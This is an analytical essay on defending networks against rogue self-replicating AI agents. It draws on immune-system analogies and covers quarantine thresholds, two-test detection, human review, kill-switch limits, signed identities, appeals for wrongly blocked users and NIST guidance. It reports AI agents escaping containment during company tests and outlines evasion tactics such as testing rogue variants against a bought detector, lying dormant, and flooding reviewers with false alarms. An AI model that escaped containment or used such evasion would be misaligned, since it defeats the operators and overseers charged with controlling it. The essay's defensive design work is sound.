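Egg Syntax also raised the problem that freely replicating defenders spend resources on useful work, so agents that only survive and spread may outcompete them. If rogue agents produced 10 per cent more copies each week than defenders did, populations that started equal would reach nearly seven rogues per defender after 20 weeks. The defenders could keep up by destroying about one rogue in 11 each week, or by having enough outside funding to copy themselves faster.

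The defenders would compete in the same way. If a mutation made one defender in 1,000 stop patrolling and leave 10 per cent more copies each week than the rest, its descendants would outnumber the working defenders after about 73 weeks. They might only waste computing power, but further mutations could make them steal money or attack legitimate agents. Egg Syntax compared harmful mutations in defenders to leukaemia and other cancers of the immune system.

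Egg Syntax therefore thought that letting defenders reproduce was probably a bad idea. The danger is greater for Vermeer's digital vermin, because they are supposed to rewrite themselves, and a copy that lost its kill switch would survive when people used the switch on the others. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warned that once an agent starts replicating beyond its original infrastructure, "there is no single off switch". The warning was about rogue agents but applies equally to defenders.

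An operator can avoid most of this by copying every defender from a trusted original and preventing the copies from copying themselves. A mutation in one defender is then not copied into others. *Hephaestus* (2026), a proposal for research on AI in cybersecurity, similarly asks how to design and govern a "bounded population" of defensive agents. Its agents would share what they learned, though, so a mistaken lesson could spread among them even if their number were fixed.

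Even defenders that work as intended could make the rogues harder to find. A commenter on Egg Syntax's post compared incomplete suppression to the overuse of antibiotics, which leaves resistant bacteria to multiply. The commenter advised using a measure only if it was reasonably sure to eliminate every replicator in its environment. Egg Syntax agreed, provided that the replicators were already evolving.

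Taken literally, this advice would rule out almost every defence, including ones that would prevent a great deal of harm. Resistance also develops only if the surviving rogues differ from the eliminated ones in a way that their copies inherit. If a hosting company closed servers at random, the surviving rogues would be no harder to detect than before. But defenders that judge agents by their behaviour would tend to miss the rogues that look most like legitimate agents. The remaining rogues would be harder to catch without also attacking legitimate agents, so the defence could become less accurate over time even if its software didn't change.

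### Missing preparations and missing error rates

The RAND exercise helped identify preparations that a government would need to make before a crisis. To shut down selected machines, for example, officials would need agreements with the companies that make and operate them, some of which are foreign. They would also need communications that do not depend on compromised networks, and backups for services such as finance and health care. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) likewise advised AI developers to prepare fast and flexible containment measures.

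These preparations have become more urgent since the exercise. The think tank CNAS reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in summer 2026 that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that AI capabilities have grown faster than the ability to detect a loss of control.

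Neither Vermeer's paper nor the exercise can show how often a defence would attack legitimate systems. The paper reports no software tests. In the exercise, the organisers decided what had happened and told the participants in the second turn that rogue agents were responsible. The participants did not use a working detector on a mix of rogue and legitimate agents, so there were no false positives to count. Repeating the scenario would not change this, though it could show whether other officials made similar choices.

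The organisers of a modified exercise could measure part of the problem by secretly marking ten of 200 simulated data centres as infected, giving participants imperfect evidence about each one, and counting how many healthy centres they disconnected. Repeating the exercise with better evidence would show how much that number falls when attribution improves. The participants' error rate would apply to a real crisis only if the evidence were about as unreliable as real detectors are.

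## How AI defence differs from immunity, and which restraints that allows

Unlike immune systems, defences against rogue AI can use tools such as digital signatures and backups, but they must also work across an internet with many owners and against attackers who can plan ahead. These differences affect which restraints could protect legitimate agents and users, and how well each would work.

### Advantages over the immune system

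Somayaji and colleagues treated the protein fragments on a cell's surface as signs of the cell's behaviour, since proteins do most of its work. They contrasted this with cryptography, in which a computer proves its identity with a secret. A microbe can evolve a protein that resembles one of the body's own, but a rogue agent can't forge a secure digital signature without stealing the secret key. However, a signature shows only who issued an agent, so it can't reveal whether the agent has drifted from its instructions.

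An operator can restore a wrongly deleted program within minutes if someone kept a copy, but the body has no such backup for its organs. Once T cells have destroyed most of the cells that make insulin, a person with type 1 diabetes usually needs insulin for life. Somayaji and colleagues recommended making the parts of a computer system disposable, as cells are, but noted that a network could tolerate losing computers only if most of them were somewhat interchangeable. Many agents are not interchangeable, because they hold information that other copies lack. An agent that has worked on a legal case for three months may hold notes that exist nowhere else, so its operator would have to save its memory as well as its program.

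People can also correct a computer defence more precisely than doctors can correct an immune system. Doctors can rarely remove just the immune cells that attack a patient's joints, so they usually suppress much of the immune response, which leaves the patient more open to infection. An administrator can find a faulty rule and remove only that one. A detector that learned from examples is harder to correct, because its developer can see which agents it flagged but may not know why. The developer can still restore an earlier version.

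### Disadvantages on the internet

An immune system defends one body, but the internet has many owners, and an agent that one company trusts is foreign to another company's defence. Two defences can also attack each other. Suppose a client asks a security firm to have its agent scan the client's suppliers for weaknesses. A supplier's defence detects an unknown program probing its machines and blocks it. The firm's defence may then classify the supplier's machines as hostile. A medical parallel is graft-versus-host disease, in which immune cells from a bone marrow transplant attack the patient who received it.

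Autoimmune disease doesn't spread from person to person, because each person's immune cells carry a different set of receptors. Somayaji and colleagues wanted computers to have similarly varied defences, but many companies buy the same few security products, so a single faulty update can reach all of them within hours.

Varied defences would have a drawback for legitimate agents, though. Suppose an agent visits 50 websites whose defences each have a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. If all 50 use the same detector and it always classifies the agent the same way, the agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing access to every site. If the detectors make independent errors, the agent has a 4.9 per cent chance of being blocked by at least one site. The average number of blocked visits is the same in both cases. Varied defences replace a rare loss of all 50 sites with more frequent blocks, usually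 at a single site. This is better for an agent that can use another site instead, but worse for one that needs all 50 to finish its task.

Attackers on the internet can also prepare in ways that pathogens can't. Schrom and colleagues point out that a population of parasites cannot anticipate which of its protein fragments a host will detect, because the host makes its receptors at random. An attacker who buys a commercial defence can test rogue agents against it in private. If the detector catches 99 per cent of them and the results are independent, an attacker who tries 100 versions has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The attacker can then release copies of that version alone. Vendors could make these tests less useful by giving each customer a differently trained detector.

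Somayaji and colleagues considered confidentiality the most important limit of the analogy. Computer security has to protect private information, whereas a body has nothing private to protect from its own immune system. A monitor that reads every message between an agent and its AI model may make fewer mistakes, but it exposes the user's business to whoever runs it.

### Why wrongly blocked users have a claim

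A body can sacrifice its cells. In evolutionary terms a skin cell loses nothing by dying, because the same genes survive in the rest of the body. A small business has no such stake in a network that quarantines its agent. The business has its own customers and deadlines, and it may have a contract that entitles it to use the network.

Schrom and colleagues argue that the goals of immunity and computer security are more alike than they seem. A security company limits the burden on its customers so that they will keep using its products, much as natural selection favours an immune system that doesn't waste energy or interfere with other organs. This argument works for paying customers, but the company has little reason to spare strangers, who bear many of the false alarms and have no business to take elsewhere.

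In the example of 10 million agents, quarantining about 10,000 legitimate ones was justified because it did less harm in total than leaving 100 rogues free. But the 10,000 users lost work so that everyone else would be safer. They still have a reasonable claim to have their agents released quickly and, if the loss was serious, to be compensated. The network's operators also have a duty to look for restraints that would have spared these users.

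### Testing against benign activity

The thymus discards many T cells that react to the body's own proteins. Somayaji and colleagues suggested reserving one computer, or a small group, to select a network's detectors in a similar way and send them to the other machines. In the LISYS simulations, longer training on normal traffic reduced false alarms, which is some evidence for this restraint.

Such testing fails when it leaves something out, as McAfee's did in 2010, and a low average error rate can hide the omission. A false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent among 10 million agents allows about 10,000 mistakes, which could include all of, say, 5,000 agents that schedule hospital operations. Testers should therefore measure the rate separately for each important kind of agent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate for one kind is below 0.1 per cent, they need about 3,000 representative cases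 without a false alarm, or about 150,000 cases for 50 kinds.

An automated test could handle 3,000 cases, but finding that many representative cases of an unusual agent is harder, and no test can include behaviour that doesn't exist yet. Staged release would catch some of the remaining mistakes, mainly those that affect common agents.

### Requiring a second sign

A T cell needs co-stimulation as well as a matching antigen. Suppose that the defence in the example likewise quarantines an agent only if two tests flag it. Both tests have a sensitivity of 99 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and their errors are independent. The second test also flags 98 of the 99 rogues that the first flags, but only about ten of the roughly 10,000 legitimate agents that the first flags by mistake.

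Assuming that the two tests err independently is optimistic. If the second test also flags a tenth of the first test's false alarms, about 1,000 legitimate agents remain in quarantine. The table compares the results, again with a false quarantine counted as one unit of harm and a missed rogue agent as 1,000.

| Rule for quarantine | Rogues stopped | Legitimate agents stopped | Precision | Total harm |
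|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 99 | 10,000 | 1% | 11,000 |
| Two tests, independent errors | 98 | 10 | 91% | 2,000 |
| Two tests, a tenth of false alarms shared | 98 | 1,000 | 9% | 3,000 |

Even if the tests share some errors, the second is well worth having, because it spares about 9,000 legitimate agents and misses one more rogue. It would do more harm than good only if the tests shared about nine-tenths of their false alarms, or if a missed rogue did more than about 9,000 times as much harm as a false quarantine.

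Developers can reduce shared errors by basing one test on strange behaviour and the other on actual harm, such as deleted files or stolen passwords. The second test examines only about 10,100 agents, so it can be slower and more expensive than a test that runs on all 10 million.

Waiting for actual harm can be a serious mistake, however. If half the rogues had done nothing visibly harmful by the time of the second test, that test would clear them, and the defence would stop only about 49 rogues. Total harm could then reach about 51,000 units, nearly five times as much as with one test. Some rogues would have good reason to avoid visible damage. Schrom and colleagues compare spyware to cytomegalovirus, a herpesvirus that escapes detection by lying dormant for long periods, because spyware can't collect data from a computer that has stopped working. An agent that only the first test has flagged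 should therefore keep working, but with fewer permissions and closer monitoring.

### Graded and reversible responses

The immune response also increases in steps, from local inflammation to a large population of T cells, and molecules such as PD-1 can reduce it again. Somayaji and colleagues imagined a defensive program that could slow, suspend, kill or restart a misbehaving process. A policy for AI agents could match the response to the evidence in a similar way:

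1. After a weak sign of trouble, the defence records more of the agent's actions.
2. If one test flags the agent, the defence blocks actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions.
3. If both tests flag it, the defence pauses the agent, saves its memory and notifies its user.
4. A person then decides whether to release it, restore an earlier copy or delete it.

If a quarantine would hold an agent securely, deleting it instead only makes mistakes more harmful, even when the agent has failed both tests. In the example, an agent that fails both tests has at least a 9 per cent probability of being rogue. This is above the deletion threshold of nearly 5 per cent, but that threshold came from comparing deletion with doing nothing.

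Let *p* be the probability that the agent is rogue and *e* the probability that a rogue escapes from quarantine. A wrongful deletion does 50 units of harm, 49 more than a wrongful quarantine. Deletion is then better than quarantine if:

*p* × *e* × 1,000 > (1 − *p*) × 49

If an agent has a 9 per cent chance of being rogue, deleting it makes sense only if a rogue would have at least about an even chance of escaping quarantine. If the agent has a 91 per cent chance of being rogue, a 0.5 per cent chance of escape is enough to justify deletion. Better quarantines therefore make deletion less necessary, even against agents that are probably rogue.

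Deletion can also destroy evidence. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI when the agent has already acted*, a law firm's guide, warns that an agent's working memory may exist only in temporary storage. Killing the process can erase the record of what the agent was trying to do. Regulators and injured third parties may need that record, and it could also clear an innocent agent.

The evidence for graded responses is encouraging but limited. The delays that pH imposed slowed real attacks but also froze users' displays. Saul (2026), who leads an Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to security incidents, recommends that companies prepare a decision tree showing what they can isolate "without breaking production" and what damage doing nothing would cause. For an agent that controls a ventilator, even a short pause may belong with deletion among the most severe responses.

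### Human review after a temporary quarantine

If people had to approve every quarantine in advance, a fast rogue agent would have time to act. A rogue that doubled its numbers every ten minutes would grow from one copy to 64 during an hour's wait. If the defence instead pauses a suspected agent first and a person reviews the case within an hour, a rogue makes no copies in the meantime, and a legitimate agent loses at most an hour's work.

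Pressure to contain AI intrusions faster is growing. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reported that the US government's cybersecurity agency wanted tighter access controls and "advance authorization" after intrusions across government and critical infrastructure. If that means permission to contain an agent without asking first, an organisation could grant it for short quarantines and still require a person's approval for deletion.

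The amount of review depends heavily on the detector. Suppose each case takes 15 minutes. A network using one test would have about 10,100 agents to review, which would take 316 people an eight-hour day. With two independent tests, four people could do it. If the two tests shared a tenth of their false alarms, it would take 35 people.

Low precision also makes careless review hard to spot. If only 1 per cent of quarantined agents are rogue, a reviewer who releases every agent without looking will be right 99 per cent of the time, but will free every rogue. If 91 per cent are rogue, a reviewer who upholds every quarantine will be right 91 per cent of the time, but will keep every innocent agent locked up. The network could detect both habits by mixing in cases whose correct answers are already known.

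Reviewing quarantines takes much less labour than watching agents directly. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models in test environments, because there is so much data to examine (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

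A temporary quarantine also needs a rule for what happens if it expires before anyone reviews the case. If the defence releases the agent, an attacker can flood the reviewers with false alarms and wait for the quarantine to expire. If the defence keeps holding the agent, the quarantine may become permanent through neglect. One compromise is to let the agent resume with permission to read data but not to send or change anything. Reviewers should start with agents that do urgent work or that many others depend on.

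### An authority that can halt the defence

In an AI defence, the equivalent of regulatory T cells would be a person or separate program that can suspend the defence. The power to suspend it should not depend on systems that the defence can cut off, and should not belong solely to a security team whose bosses judge it by the attacks it misses.

People may be too slow to halt a mass error, as they were in the CrowdStrike outage, but an automatic limit could act sooner. In the one-test example, a full check of the network normally quarantines about 10,000 agents. If the defence had to stop at 20,000 and call a person, a faulty update could quarantine at most 0.2 per cent of the 10 million agents instead of all of them.

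The limit could also protect an attacker, much as PD-L1 protects many tumours. A rogue agent would exceed the limit if it made 50,000 copies of itself or provoked enough false alarms. Reaching the limit should therefore narrow the defence without turning it off, for example by letting it quarantine further agents only if they fail both tests.

Somayaji and colleagues proposed that defensive programs monitor one another, which they expected to reduce the danger from a detector that went rogue. This could catch a single faulty copy, but it would miss a fault shared by every copy, because each would treat the others' behaviour as normal.

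### Signed agent identities

The body has no equivalent of a signature issued by a central authority, though the protein fragments that cells display serve some of the same purpose. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard that builds on existing web technology, lets an AI agent's operator publish a public key and sign the agent's web requests with the matching private key. A website can then check that a request came from that operator.

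A website's operator may also want to know whether a user authorised the agent. In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues proposed adding this information to the systems that already let people sign in to one website with an account from another. Their design has one credential for the user, another for the agent, and a delegation credential that links them and sets out what the agent may do and for how long. A defence could then check an agent's actions against those permissions, and would have less need to guess whether an unusual purchase was legitimate.

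Credentials could also help a defence decide where to look for rogues. Suppose that 9 million of the 10 million agents have valid credentials, and that 90 of the 100 rogues are among the million that don't. If the defence ran a single test on only the agents without valid credentials, it would stop 89 rogues and about 1,000 legitimate agents. Extending the test to all agents would stop ten more rogues and about 9,000 more legitimate agents, which is barely worthwhile at the costs in the example.

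This benefit disappears if rogues are as likely as other agents to have credentials. Agents that escape from a leading AI company's tests could well have valid signatures. The victim could still use a signature to find out whom to call, which matters when a response is urgent. However, a rogue with a stolen key would get the trust the real owner had earned, so issuers need to be able to cancel keys quickly.

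Honest agents without credentials would face more suspicion, as honest defenders outside verified-access programmes already do. A website could reduce this by requiring signatures only for actions that could do serious damage.

### Appeal and restoration

AI defence can let users appeal when it stops their agent, whereas a healthy cell attacked by a T cell has no appeal. The body can replace the lost tissue, but this doesn't establish that the attack was a mistake. An appeal has to do more than restart the agent. The operator should tell the user what happened and have a person reconsider the decision. If the stop was a mistake, the operator should restore the agent's memory and permissions. It should also withdraw any warning it sent to other defences and record the false alarm, or the next day's check may stop the same agent again.

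The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires something similar of online platforms. All but the smallest must give reasons when they suspend a user's account for breaking their terms, and must handle complaints free of charge, under the supervision of qualified staff. A traveller whose agent is blocked while visiting an airline's website without an account would have more trouble finding anyone to complain to.

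Compensating users who are wrongly quarantined could improve the defence as well as help them. A network operator that bears only a tenth of the harm from a false quarantine has a reason to set its threshold too low. If it had to pay users for the other nine-tenths, its best threshold would be the one that takes everyone's losses into account. But users would have to prove their losses, which can be difficult. A shop can show what it usually sells in an hour, but a researcher may not be able to put a price on a spoiled experiment.

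Attackers will use appeals too, perhaps submitting thousands to delay honest ones or studying the reasons for each decision to learn how the detector works. Requiring a verified user, rather than the agent, to make the appeal would reduce the volume. The operator could also identify the action that caused the quarantine without revealing the rule behind it, though this would make it harder for the user to show that the rule was wrong.

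### Whether NIST's guidance covers mistaken containment

In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for AI agents that act outside their instructions. It advises organisations to limit agents' access, define responses in advance and build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly.

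The guidance does not explicitly provide for people whose agents have been wrongly contained by a defence. It defines a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, and a "near-miss", which creates a foreseeable risk of one. Neither term covers shutting down an agent that did nothing wrong. The NSA's (2026) announcement of the guidance gave examples of the harm it was meant to address, such as stolen data and compromised systems, all caused by agents.

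None of the ten practices is about mistaken containment. The one on recovery is titled "Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming SI Agent Activity" (SI stands for "super intelligence", the government's preferred term for AI). That suits an agent that misbehaved better than one contained by mistake. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complained more broadly that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

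The guidance omits this partly because it is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and a company that wrongly stops its own test loses only its own time. But NIST, NSA and CISA add that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents, whose customers could lose much more.

Several of the practices would indirectly help users who are wrongly contained. Clear instructions about an agent's task give a monitor something definite to compare the agent's actions with. Single-use computing environments make it easier to isolate one agent without stopping others. The agencies recommend a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents, and an operator could also use it to accept reports of mistaken quarantines. The agencies also recommend that organisations validate their monitors, and organisations could count false alarms at the same time.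 According to Johnson, the guidance also cautions against relying only on AI to restrain AI, and recommends that executives be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

The agencies could close the gap by adding mistaken containment as a third type of event, alongside incidents and near-misses. Organisations would then record how many legitimate agents they stopped, how long each stayed in quarantine and whether its user got the work back.
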